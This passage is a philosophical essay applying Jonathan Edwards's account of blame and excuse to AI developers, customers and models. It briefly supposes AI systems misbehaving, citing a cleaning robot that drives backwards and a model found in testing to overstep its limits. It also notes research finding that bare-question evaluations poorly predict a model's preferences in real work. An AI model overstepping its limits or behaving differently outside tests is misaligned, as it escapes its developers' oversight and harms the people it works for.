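Edwards held that producing wickedness is one wrong and the wickedness produced is another. In *The Essence of the Virtue and Vice of Dispositions of the Heart* he qualifies the second with "if there be any produced". An AI model may not be wicked, but the developer's wrong does not depend on that, so a careless developer cannot escape guilt by blaming the model. If the model is a moral agent, its makers are like the father who taught his son to despise foreigners, and they remain guilty of the teaching. If it is not, they must answer for the harm it does, as someone who poisons a well must answer for the sickness it causes.

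It follows that blame on the developer, the customer or the model does not reduce the blame on the others. A company that trains a model badly does one wrong, and a customer who gives the model access to files it does not need may do another.

Developers cannot use Edwards's defence of God, that God only withheld an influence and put no evil into anyone, because training directly strengthens particular tendencies. Xu quotes the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who points out that people choose the learning algorithm, the data and when a system is ready for release, and can easily keep a record of all three. Even if a bad tendency came from the human writing in the data, someone at the company chose that data.

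Unlike the father, most developers did not want the bad result. The makers of the cleaning robot, for example, did not want it to drive backwards. On Edwards's principles, blaming them requires finding something wrong in their own wills, such as caring more about a release date than about the people the model might hurt. If they took all the care they should have, there may be nobody to blame for the harm.

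Edwards's account of excuses applies to developers too. Lack of understanding excuses people unless they had the means of learning and ignored them. Trhlik and colleagues found that a model's answers to bare questions can be a poor guide to its preferences in ordinary work, and they urge evaluators to test a model in several settings. A company that now asks only bare questions and then sells the model for every kind of work has little excuse for what it failed to notice. A company that tested its model properly, found that the model overstepped its limits and released it anyway could not plead ignorance.
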